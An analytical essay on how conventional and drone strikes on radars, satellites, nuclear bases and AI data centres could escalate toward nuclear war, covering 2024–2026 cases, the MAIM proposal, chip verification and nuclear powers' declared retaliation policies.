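On 23 May 2024, a Ukrainian drone hit the Armavir radar station in southern Russia, part of the system that warns of nuclear missiles. Its two radars have a range of about 6,000 km. A satellite image published in The War Zone's *Strike on Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is a Big Deal* (2024) shows significant damage to one of them. Four days later, Ukraine attacked a similar radar at Orsk, 1,800 km from the Ukrainian border, according to Babel's *GUR drones damaged Russian strategic radars "Voronezh-M" and "Voronezh-DM"* (2024). Neither attack has a reported connection with AI.

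Ukraine's reasons for striking the Armavir radar are unclear. In Bloomberg News' *Ukraine Says It Struck Anti-Missile Defense Radar in Russia* (2024), a Ukrainian intelligence source described Armavir as a tactical military target. RFE/RL reported a suggestion that the radar could track the American-made ATACMS missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, doubted this because the radar can't detect anything over Crimea below about 20 km, due to the Earth's curvature, and may not be connected to the air defences there (Charter97's *Ukraine Breaks Through Russia's Nuclear 'Shield'* (2024)).

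If Podvig is right, damaging the radar did little to help Ukraine in the conventional war, so Russia would have had more reason to suspect another purpose. Acton's "misinterpreted warning" could begin this way. American officials feared that Russia would see the strikes as an attempt to weaken its nuclear deterrent, and Washington raised the matter with Ukraine (Liang 2024, *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*). But Ukraine had no nuclear missiles to launch through the gap in radar coverage. To fear a nuclear strike, Russia would have had to believe that the United States was planning one and had left Ukraine to attack the radars first.

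In November 2026, Ukraine struck another radar, the MRIK-VKO air and space surveillance radar in the Smolensk region, according to its military intelligence agency (Militarnyi's *Defense Intelligence of Ukraine Confirms Strike on Russian Aerospace Surveillance Facility* (2026)). The agency said the radar could detect cruise missiles up to 2,500 km away (quoted in 24 Канал's *ГУР знищило унікальний комплекс повітряно-космічної розвідки Росії* (2026)). That range is hard to reconcile with the radar's geometry, because even at 500 km it can't detect anything below an altitude of 23 km, and cruise missiles fly much lower than that.

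In Militarnyi's *Russians Turned MRIK-VKO Radar Station Toward Ukraine Before DIU Strike* (2026), analysts compare satellite images of the radar from September 2024 and October 2026. In the earlier image, the antenna faced Poland and other NATO countries. By October 2026, Russia had turned it about 45 degrees to cover all the territory under Ukraine's control. Facing that way, it could detect ballistic missiles heading for Moscow and send their positions to the city's missile defences.

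Turning the radar towards Ukraine made it a more obvious target in the conventional war, which may have made the attack less alarming. But Moscow's missile defences also protect the national leadership against nuclear attack, so the radar was still relevant to nuclear war. These accounts come from Ukrainian officials and open-source analysts and do not show how Russian commanders understood the strike. AI would most plausibly contribute to such attacks through surveillance, since software can compare images of thousands of sites and flag an antenna that has moved.

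### India and Pakistan in May 2025

India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April, and India blamed Pakistan. On 7 May, India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and on 10 May it fired missiles at Pakistani air bases. One base, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Another, at Sargodha, is near the Kirana Hills, where some analysts suspect that Pakistan stores nuclear weapons.

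India denied hitting the hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation. Pakistan retaliated with conventional missiles and drones. Its military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said there was no such meeting. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

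The announcement may have been a nuclear signal that Pakistan quickly withdrew, or just confusion. Either way, the strikes brought nuclear command into the crisis within four days, even though India had no known intention of attacking it. An Indian general later said that AI had helped the army combine intelligence and identify targets, though it would hardly have been needed to find an air base beside a large city.

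Trinkunas and Lin wrote in 2026 that Pakistan's nuclear weapons had so far deterred major Indian retaliation for terrorist attacks. India's missile strikes on several Pakistani air bases are hard to reconcile with that claim, unless "major" means an invasion. Pakistan's longer-term response was also conventional. In August 2025 it announced a rocket force for conventional missiles, which would give its leaders more ways to answer an attack without using nuclear weapons.

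### Drones over nuclear bases

In November 2024, the US Air Force confirmed that small drones had flown over several of its bases in England, including Lakenheath, which was preparing to host American nuclear bombs. A year later, Belgium reported drones over Kleine-Brogel and Dutch troops fired at drones over Volkel, two bases thought to hold American nuclear bombs. In December 2025, French authorities reported five drones over Île Longue, the home port of France's missile submarines, and guards used a jammer against the drones.

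At the time, none of these governments could say who was responsible. The Dutch troops recovered no wreckage, so investigators had little evidence of what kind of drones they were or whether they used AI. Some reported drones may have been ordinary aircraft or lights, since guards who expect drones are more likely to mistake other things for them.

The flights did no known damage, but Spider's Web has made them more worrying. A small drone over a bomber base might be taking pictures, testing the guards' reactions or carrying explosives, and the guards may have less than a minute to decide which. France normally keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, so an attack on Île Longue wouldn't remove its ability to retaliate. Drones could do more harm to a nuclear force that relies on bombs stored at a few air bases, especially by damaging the aircraft meant to carry them. Uncertainty about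 who sent the drones would also help a third party trying to provoke a war between two nuclear powers.

### Satellites

Most attacks on satellites have been jamming or hacking. About an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's military used. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. The attack didn't harm the satellite, but it spread beyond Ukraine and cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 German wind turbines. It had no known connection to nuclear forces or AI. An attack on a network that also carried nuclear orders could spread in the same way.

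Many satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. American infrared satellites watch for nuclear missile launches, but in January 2020 they also helped warn American troops in Iraq of an Iranian attack with conventional missiles. GPS satellites guide conventional weapons and carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Jamming GPS receivers on the ground, which has become common around Ukraine and the Baltic Sea, doesn't affect those sensors, but destroying the satellites would.

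No country is known to have destroyed another's satellite. Trinkunas and Lin cite anti-satellite tests by China in 2007 and India in 2019 as signs of the risk to satellites that nuclear forces depend on, but each country destroyed its own satellite. Russia did the same in 2021, and it has sent other satellites close to foreign ones. In early 2020, American officials said two Russian satellites were following an American spy satellite, but they didn't report an attack.

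Approaches of this kind can be slow. Many communications and warning satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, where they stay above the same point on the equator. If a satellite moves about 78 km above or below that orbit, it drifts by one degree a day, or roughly 740 km. It needs to change its speed by only about 3 metres per second to start drifting and the same again to stop. At that rate, it would reach a target ten degrees away in ten days.

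AI can help the defender notice an approaching satellite when it first changes speed slightly rather than when it arrives, which might give ten days' warning instead of one. False alarms would also be a problem here. If 500 satellites each make a routine adjustment every two weeks, there are about 36 adjustments a day, and a program that mistakes 1% of them for threats would raise a false alarm about every three days. For an attacker, AI could steer a satellite through the last few kilometres without waiting for instructions from the ground, but it can't supply more fuel or make the satellite invisible.

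Even perfect tracking wouldn't reveal the approaching satellite's purpose, because one sent to take photographs behaves much like one sent to attack until the last moment. If it is approaching a warning satellite, the warning satellite's owner may have to choose between moving it, which uses fuel and may interrupt its coverage, and accepting the risk of leaving it in place.

### How new weapons became normal

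Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, studied how officials and experts reacted to four weapons that Russia first used in Ukraine. Before the war, many of them thought nothing could stop hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. In May 2023, Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal, one of Russia's hypersonic missiles, with an American Patriot system. Ukraine has since reportedly stopped about a quarter of the Kinzhals it tried to intercept. By the end of 2024, it had reportedly intercepted just over a third of Russia's Tsirkon missiles, which many experts consider more capable than the Kinzhal.

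By contrast, analysts at first underestimated Russia's glide bombs, which are old bombs fitted with kits that add wings and satellite guidance. They saw the use of these bombs as a sign of desperation, but the bombs proved very hard to stop, and Russia ordered over 70,000 of the kits for 2025. Tracy found that experts soon came to treat all four weapons as an ordinary part of war, and argues that correcting such early misjudgments can lower the risk of escalation, because a weapon's owner becomes less overconfident and its enemies less anxious.

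The fourth weapon, Russia's Oreshnik missile, shows a limit to that reassurance. When Russia first fired it, at the city of Dnipro in November 2024, Ukrainian officials initially said it was an intercontinental missile, a type that countries deploy only to carry nuclear warheads. The mistake was harmless because Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to fire back. A nuclear power that made the same mistake about a missile in flight might have only minutes to correct it.

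Nobody has yet tried a disarming attack, so people also can't use experience to correct their beliefs about one. Tracy's study leaves out small drones, which destroyed Russian bombers, and mostly covers reactions in NATO countries rather than Russia.

Attacks on nuclear assets may be becoming normal. If Russia comes to expect Ukrainian drone strikes on its radars, each new one should alarm it less. But attackers may also become bolder, and real preparation for nuclear war would be harder to tell from another drone raid.

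### What Ukraine's war suggests about nuclear threats

Trinkunas and Lin think the war may be an example of the stability-instability paradox. Russia has invaded a neighbour and Western countries have openly armed it, yet both sides have avoided nuclear war. New technology has let each side do serious harm to the other without starting a nuclear war. They add that it is too early to be sure of the lesson.

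Russia's nuclear threats did have some effect. Putin put his nuclear forces on a special alert at the start of the invasion, and in autumn 2022 the Biden administration was seriously worried that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The administration became more cautious about which weapons it supplied. Trinkunas and Lin observe that Ukraine responded by building its own long-range drones and cruise missiles. Russia's threats therefore encouraged Ukraine to develop weapons that the United States couldn't withhold.

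They also suggest that Ukraine's success could make other countries less eager to acquire nuclear weapons, if drones and missiles can impose such costs on a nuclear power. Some governments may instead become more eager, concluding that Russia would not have invaded if Ukraine had had nuclear weapons.

### From Ukraine to a war between nuclear powers

The attacks on Russia and Pakistan are good evidence against the idea that any strike on a nuclear power's strategic forces will bring nuclear retaliation. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, even though its declared thresholds for nuclear use mention attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces. But a substantial risk of retaliation can't be ruled out from about five cases, counting the bomber raid, the three radar strikes and India's missile attacks as one each.

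| Chance that each attack leads to nuclear use | Chance that all five pass without it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 45% | 5% |

Five attacks without nuclear retaliation would be unsurprising even if each had carried a 10% risk of it. The table also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because four of the five attacks had the same attacker and victim in the same war. If Putin is unusually cautious about nuclear weapons, or was confident of winning without them, all four results reflect that.

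A war between the United States and China or Russia could involve far more attacks of this kind. If each had an independent 1% chance of provoking a nuclear response, 100 attacks would have a 63% chance of provoking at least one. Each attack would probably also be riskier than Ukraine's. When Ukraine damaged a warning radar, Russia could be almost certain that no Ukrainian nuclear missile would follow, but it couldn't be that certain after an attack by the United States.

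A government's response would also depend on how much damage it suffered. Ukraine destroyed a small part of one of Russia's three kinds of strategic nuclear forces, and India didn't knowingly hit any of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, so Russia and Pakistan could both wait without losing their ability to retaliate. Theorists of "use them or lose them" worry about a government that has to decide what to do while conventional weapons are destroying most of its nuclear arsenal, and no government has yet faced that decision. The attackers also probably chose targets that they expected to hit without provoking a nuclear response, so these cases are weak evidence of how governments would respond to riskier attacks.

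Some of the cases may also have been more dangerous than they appear. Trinkunas and Lin recall a night during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 when a bear tried to get into a military base in Minnesota and set off alarms across the region. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm sounded, announcing that war had begun. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed fighters took off. The political scientist Scott Sagan described the incident in a book three decades later. If Russian or Pakistani officers came close to a similar mistake in 2024 or 2025, the public may not learn of it for just as long.

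## Data centres and AI projects as targets

AI has made targets of data centres, the buildings full of servers on which companies and militaries train and run AI models. A government might attack one to hurt an enemy in a war, as Iran, Russia and Ukraine all did in 2026. It might also attack one in peacetime to stop a rival from developing AI that could neutralise the attacker's nuclear weapons.

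### Concentrated, useful and exposed

The world has more than 12,000 data centres, in 179 countries, according to CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* gives their historical average size as about 9,300 square metres, but those built for advanced AI can be far larger. The planners of Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi, first imagined it covering 26 square kilometres (ten square miles). Nobody can hide a site that large or move it in a crisis. The cooling units and generators often stand outside, and Winter-Levy told the *Financial Times* that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline.

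Militaries use the same commercial data centres as banks and taxi apps. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the Pentagon's cloud and command networks run on commercial infrastructure. Several news organisations said that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's servers, to assess intelligence and identify targets during their strikes on Iran.

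The capability-vulnerability paradox is that whatever makes a force effective also gives its enemy something to attack. Suppose two armies each have a fighting strength of 100 without AI and 150 with it. Each has let go of the analysts and equipment that AI replaced, so its strength drops to 60 if it loses its data centres. Whichever army destroys the other's data centres first gains an advantage of 150 to 60. If both had kept practising their old methods, the advantage would be only 150 to 100, and striking first would be less tempting.

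The incentive begins with conventional forces but could spread to nuclear ones if the weakened side had no other way to avoid defeat. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told *Fortune* that local wars could widen as enemies attack the distant data centres that control drones.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise missile targets in 2022. Such attacks were rare until 2026, when a conservative count reached 27 by 17 October, according to CEOBS.

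On 1 March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes the attack as part of Iran's response to the American and Israeli strikes that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline (Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*). Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the Gulf.

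Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted Amazon's data centre in Bahrain because of its possible role in American military and intelligence work. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) instead describes a strategy of responding to military power by causing economic harm. It isn't publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any American military computing. Iran's Revolutionary Guards later threatened Microsoft, Apple, Google and Meta by name, and the next day Iran reportedly struck the Bahrain centre again (Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*).

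Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centres in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War thought Moscow was looking for other ways to win after battlefield setbacks (quoted in The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure*). One Kyiv company kept all its services running from backup sites, but another had to shut down, which interrupted several television channels (Meduza, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'*, 2026). Russia's defence ministry said it had hit centres that supplied internet service to Ukrainian troops (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026).

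Ukraine answered in October by striking Russian data centres. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) lists five: three of the technology company Yandex's between 8 and 11 October, one belonging to Sberbank on 14 October, and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. Banking, ride-hailing and AI chatbots failed, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but it lost the use of all or part of three in four days.

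Putin said on 15 October that Russia was already retaliating and that Ukraine had "started it" (The Moscow Times, *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers*, 2026), although Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres for weeks. None of these reports mentions a nuclear threat over the attacks.

The attacks harmed AI work, but it isn't clear that any of the three attackers was aiming at it. The first Yandex site, at Sasovo, housed two of the company's three supercomputers, and the Sberbank site was an AI hub. But the Sasovo centre is inside a machine-tool plant, and The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reports that the drones struck the plant. President Zelensky described the attack as retaliation in kind (Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026)), and *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex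 Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes it as part of a wider campaign against Russia's economy.

### The argument for a preventive attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a danger that is still some way off, while a pre-emptive attack responds to one that seems imminent. The argument for attacking an AI project is preventive. Suppose country B relies on nuclear weapons to deter country A, and fears that A's lead in AI will let A find B's submarines and launchers and intercept any missiles that survive. B's threats to retaliate would then be worthless, so B has to act before A's project succeeds. Attacking also looks easier now, because A's data centres are above ground, while later ones may be underground, more numerous, or protected by better AI.

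Governments have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and the Soviet Union and China both became nuclear powers without destroying the countries that had feared them.

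The argument depends on how likely the feared outcome is and how much of the danger an attack would remove. If losing its deterrent would be as bad for B as a nuclear war, an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of starting a nuclear war is below these figures:

| Chance that A's project would end B's deterrent | Attack removes a quarter of the danger | Attack removes three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
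| 5% | 1.25% | 3.75% |
| 20% | 5% | 15% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

If losing the deterrent would be only half as bad as nuclear war, every figure is halved. Covert sabotage is easier to justify than a missile strike because it is less likely to start a war.

B could also wait and learn more. Suppose the chance that A's project is dangerous is 20%. An attack now would remove three-quarters of the danger. An attack in a year would remove only a quarter, but by then B would know whether the project was dangerous. Even though an attack would become less effective, B should attack now only if doing so has less than a 12.5% chance of starting a nuclear war. Between 12.5% and 25%, it should wait, because there is an 80% chance that it won't need to attack. Above 25%, it should never attack.

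### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded Scale AI. Their paper is about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that a state racing to be the only one with it should expect rivals to sabotage the project, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals would fear that the leading state might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the rest.

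They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoiling a training run, or making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, or disrupting a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

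Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, and this gives saboteurs cover.

The paper argues that MAIM is stabilising because data centres are much easier to sabotage than to protect. No existing defence protects an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and leave the site open to sabotage throughout construction. If every government understood this, none would start a race for sole control. The paper compares the situation to mutual assured destruction and suggests that governments agree not to fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.

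The comparison fails on timing. A country with secure nuclear-armed submarines can wait, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late.

Russia also stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres even though its own were within reach of Ukrainian drones. This is only an indirect test of MAIM, which is supposed to deter risky AI projects, not attacks on data centres. But it is a reason not to assume that governments will recognise a shared weakness and hold back.

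### Knowing when to act

Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, an AI project becomes dangerous gradually. A state that attacks a rival's project too early may be attacking an ordinary commercial product, while one that waits too long achieves nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make the escalation ladder public so that nobody mistakes one measure for another. They don't say exactly which achievement should trigger sabotage, and they list setting thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no final solution.

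B may have more time than the argument assumes. Pimpale estimates that the leader would need two to five years to build a disarming capability. B could watch for the new satellites, drones and interceptors instead of guessing when a model becomes too capable. B would have less warning of AI that could disable nuclear command by hacking, because hacking requires no new factories.

Observing an AI project is also hard. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are calculating, and a better training method may need no new building. Suppose B watches 50 large data centres, one of which houses a dangerous project, and B's spies judge each one correctly 90% of the time. On average, they would flag about five harmless sites for every dangerous one.

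Hendrycks and colleagues say that a single unknown flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. They also expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections, which would protect data centres that only serve consumers from attack.

Spying on a rival's AI project and threatening to sabotage it both carry risks. As Acton pointed out about nuclear networks, a victim who finds a spying program can't be sure it isn't there for sabotage. Lindsay's cyber commitment problem also applies, because a state that threatens to spoil a rival's training run prompts the rival to find the intruder and shut it out. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore works only if the rival believes the state could get in again by another route.

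### Whether the damage would last

The 2026 attacks give some evidence of how long the damage lasts. AWS said in September that it couldn't restore data stored only at two of the sites Iran had hit, but most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or copies. The Yandex and Sberbank facilities Ukraine hit made up about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity. By 11 November most services were working again, although full repairs could take up to six months (The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026)). Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud data and permanently lost the rest.

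AI equipment may take longer to restore. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) said the buildings use outside air for cooling, so soot could have reached circuit boards that the flames never touched. Soot conducts electricity and can short-circuit a board. Cleaning could take months, and replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years because they are scarce. The United States could replace its chips more easily than Russia, so the same damage would set it back less.

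An attack also can't destroy knowledge. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on a single two-terabyte drive. Developers also save copies during training, so an attack on an unfinished model would destroy more computing power than progress. Suppose a project runs on six equal data centres and has six months of work left. Losing one would add about five weeks, and losing three would add six months. Pimpale put the American lead over China at about seven months, so the larger delay would almost erase it, but only if the attacker could hit half the sites before the rest gained protection.

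Delay might still be enough for B if it used the time to improve its own AI or to protect its submarines. If it didn't, it would face the same decision a year later, and its rival would by then have good reason to build underground.

### Whether a nuclear-armed victim would retaliate

Russia is the only nuclear power whose territory came under attack in these cases, and it responded with further conventional strikes. The United States was already at war with Iran when Iran hit an American company's buildings in other countries. We can infer little from either case about a peacetime attack on the leading AI project of the United States or China. One Russian university estimated that Russia was three to five years behind the leaders in AI, so Ukraine couldn't have deprived it of a chance at dominance.

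Nuclear retaliation for the loss of a data centre would be hard to justify. The attack might kill few people, especially if governments follow Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to put AI data centres far from cities, and retaliation wouldn't restore the computers. But a lower death toll also makes an attack more tempting. The victim would more likely attack the other side's data centres in return, as has happened between Russia and Ukraine. Between two nuclear powers, a few rounds of such attacks could lead to the wider hostilities at the top of the escalation ladder.

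Misunderstanding is a greater danger than a deliberate nuclear reply. If the same data centre trains commercial models and processes military sensor data, destroying it could look like an attempt to blind the victim before a nuclear strike. The choice of weapon also affects this risk, because a hypersonic missile flying towards the middle of the United States looks the same on radar whether its warhead is conventional or nuclear. Small drones launched from nearby, as in Spider's Web, wouldn't cause that confusion.

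Secret or deniable attacks put less immediate pressure on the victim to respond, but they also make the victim more likely to blame the wrong country. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (OBrien 2026), Phillips O'Brien expects attacks on data centres even in conflicts short of war. In October 2026, someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, and Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the real target was probably equipment for the Starlink satellite network, which shows how uncertain the motive for such an attack can be.

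### If nuclear deterrence survives

The argument for a preventive attack is much weaker if advanced AI can't defeat a nuclear arsenal. Goldstein and Salib consider it quite possible that it can't, though they "remain unsure". They point out that nuclear weapons rely on technology from the 1940s and 1950s and are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. They accept that AI might still be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

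If nuclear arsenals remain safe, the winner of the AI race could win proxy wars and might start more of them, but it would not "rule the world". In a proxy war, nuclear powers back opposing sides without fighting each other directly. On this view, if the United States lost the race, it could no longer police the globe but could still defend its own territory. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly" that ends it. But they expect a state to feel threatened by any rival with vastly more powerful AI. Even a country with a safe arsenal might therefore sabotage a rival's project to protect its own influence abroad, though it would have less reason to risk a nuclear war over the project.

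A government that doubts its arsenal will survive has alternatives to attacking data centres, some of them worse. Goldstein and Salib mention letting more people order a launch, or building a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless it regularly receives a coded signal to hold. If such a system needed a signal every day and failed to receive one on average once in 100,000 days, it would have about a 3.6% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake over ten years. A weaker state could also threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which missile defences couldn't prevent, in the hope that the damage to the climate would punish everyone.

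### Verification and off-switches

Rivals would have less reason for either sabotage or a dead hand if they could check what each other's AI projects were doing. In the earlier example, B had to choose between attacking now, without knowing whether A's project was dangerous, and attacking later with less effect. If inspectors could tell B today, B would have no reason to attack in four cases out of five, and could act without delay in the fifth.

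Some checks could be built into AI chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose updating the chips' firmware, the basic software that runs them, so that they report their location. One way to check the report is to send the chip a coded message from a known place and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means that the chip is at most 150 km away. In optical fibre, where light travels about a third more slowly, the limit is about 100 km. Checking locations would expose a chip smuggled abroad but wouldn't reveal what it was doing.

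Chips could also keep a record of their work that the owner can't alter. If a country declared 100,000 chips and secretly used 1,000 of them for a forbidden project, inspectors who checked 500 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. But they would find nothing if the project ran on chips that the country had never declared, including older ones that can't keep such records.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI as an inspector, though they call the idea speculative. An AI program inside the data centre would read the code and report only whether the project was keeping to the agreed limits. Unlike a human inspector, who might remember secrets, the program could be made to reveal nothing else. Both governments would have to trust the program, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

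Another proposal is a joint off-switch, which would let governments stop dangerous AI projects without bombing anything. If either government could use the switch alone, a false alarm or a hacker could shut down both countries' AI, and a country planning a war might use it first to weaken the other's military. Requiring both governments to agree would be safer, but a country determined to win the AI race could refuse to use the switch. An agreement could limit the switch to chips that train new models and exclude those that run military systems, but inspectors would then have to check that nobody moved training onto the military chips.

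## What governments say they would retaliate for and what they have agreed

Some nuclear powers have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on their nuclear forces. Others promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and several are vague about what would lead them to use nuclear weapons. Governments have also made promises about AI, but these mostly concern who decides to launch nuclear weapons, not which targets AI may help to attack.

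### What each country says

| Country | General policy | Non-nuclear attack on nuclear forces, command or warning |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May use nuclear weapons first in "extreme circumstances" | Possible grounds in 2018; since 2022, a "narrow range" of unspecified attacks |
| Russia | May use them first | Possible grounds if the attack would disrupt nuclear retaliation |
| China | Will not use them first | No published exception |
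| France | May use them first to protect "vital interests" | Not specified |
| Britain | May use them first in extreme self-defence | Not specified |
| India | Will not use them first, except after a major biological or chemical attack | No published exception |
| Pakistan | May use them first | Not specified |
| North Korea | May use them first | Grounds for an automatic nuclear strike under a 2022 law |

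Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons and publishes no policy on using them.

The first Trump administration's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* describes the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States would consider using nuclear weapons. These could include attacks on civilians or infrastructure, on American or allied nuclear forces, and on the systems that command those forces or warn of attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, called this unprecedented, because the Obama administration had meant something very different by "extreme circumstances" in 2010. Taken literally, the list covers blinding a warning satellite, hacking a command post and perhaps destroying a large data centre.

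The Biden administration left the list out of its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) but still wanted nuclear weapons to deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". It considered promising never to use them first, or declaring that their sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack, but rejected both as too risky because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage. The administration didn't single out AI as a reason for keeping the nuclear option open.

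The second Trump administration is preparing its own policy. In March, Robert Kadlec, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear policy, told Congress that the arsenal must deter "nuclear and non-nuclear strategic attacks on the American homeland", according to testimony published by the think tank NIPP (2026). The Pentagon was still reviewing its strategy on 2 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026).

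In November 2024, President Putin approved a policy that sets out Russia's conditions for nuclear use (Russian Federation, 2024). One condition, carried over from 2020, is an attack on important government or military sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. A new condition is reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed the Russian border. Neither condition requires the attacker to use nuclear weapons. Russia also lowered its threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional invasion or bombardment. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that such an attack previously had to threaten "the very existence of the state", but now need only pose a "critical threat" to the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

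In a white paper of November 2025, China repeated its promise not to use nuclear weapons first (Liang 2026). The Pentagon doubts the promise and alleges that China wants low-yield warheads partly to "deter non-nuclear military actions". In earlier reports, it judged that China would probably consider a nuclear response if a non-nuclear attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces. The Pentagon has an interest in presenting China as dangerous, but nobody can enforce China's promise, and a Chinese leader would have a strong reason to break it if conventional weapons were destroying most of the country's missiles.

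French leaders deliberately leave the country's vital interests undefined, and say they could begin with a single nuclear strike as a final warning. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in 2021 it reserved the right to review this promise if emerging technologies posed a threat comparable to chemical or biological weapons. The United States had reserved a similar right in 2018 over non-nuclear attack technologies.

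Pakistan refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first because India has stronger conventional forces. In 2002, Khalid Kidwai, the general who then managed Pakistan's arsenal, gave visiting Italian researchers four examples of Indian actions that might lead to nuclear use: conquering a large part of Pakistan, destroying much of its army or air force, strangling its economy, or destabilising it politically. India's air strikes in 2025 fell well short of all four. Kidwai gave no separate threshold for attacks on Pakistan's nuclear forces, although Pakistan is one of the countries with most reason to worry about such attacks.

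North Korea's law provides for an "automatic" and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack, nuclear or not, endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The law leaves unclear whether a machine or an officer following earlier orders would launch the strike.

### Why declarations are weak evidence

Governments are often deliberately vague about what would provoke nuclear retaliation. American officials wrote in the *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* that they would keep "some ambiguity" about this. When the review came out, John Rood, the Pentagon's policy chief, declined to speculate about cases such as a massive cyberattack (*US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack*, 2018). If the threshold were precise, an attacker would know how much damage it could safely do. Vagueness may deter more attacks, but an attacker could also cross the threshold without realising.

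Governments can also make threats they don't intend to carry out. PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from a Polish foreign policy institute, argues that the 2024 revision is another attempt to frighten NATO countries out of supporting Ukraine and does not increase the danger of nuclear use in that war. Russia's later behaviour fits this reading. Ukrainian drones have crossed the border in large numbers and hit nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia has responded with conventional weapons.

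Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government would use nuclear weapons after an attack on its warning radars. If 90% of governments that would do so announce it in advance, but so do 60% of those that would not, the announcement raises the chance only to about 27%. A promise not to use nuclear weapons first has the same weakness, since a government that intended to break it would still have good reasons to make it.

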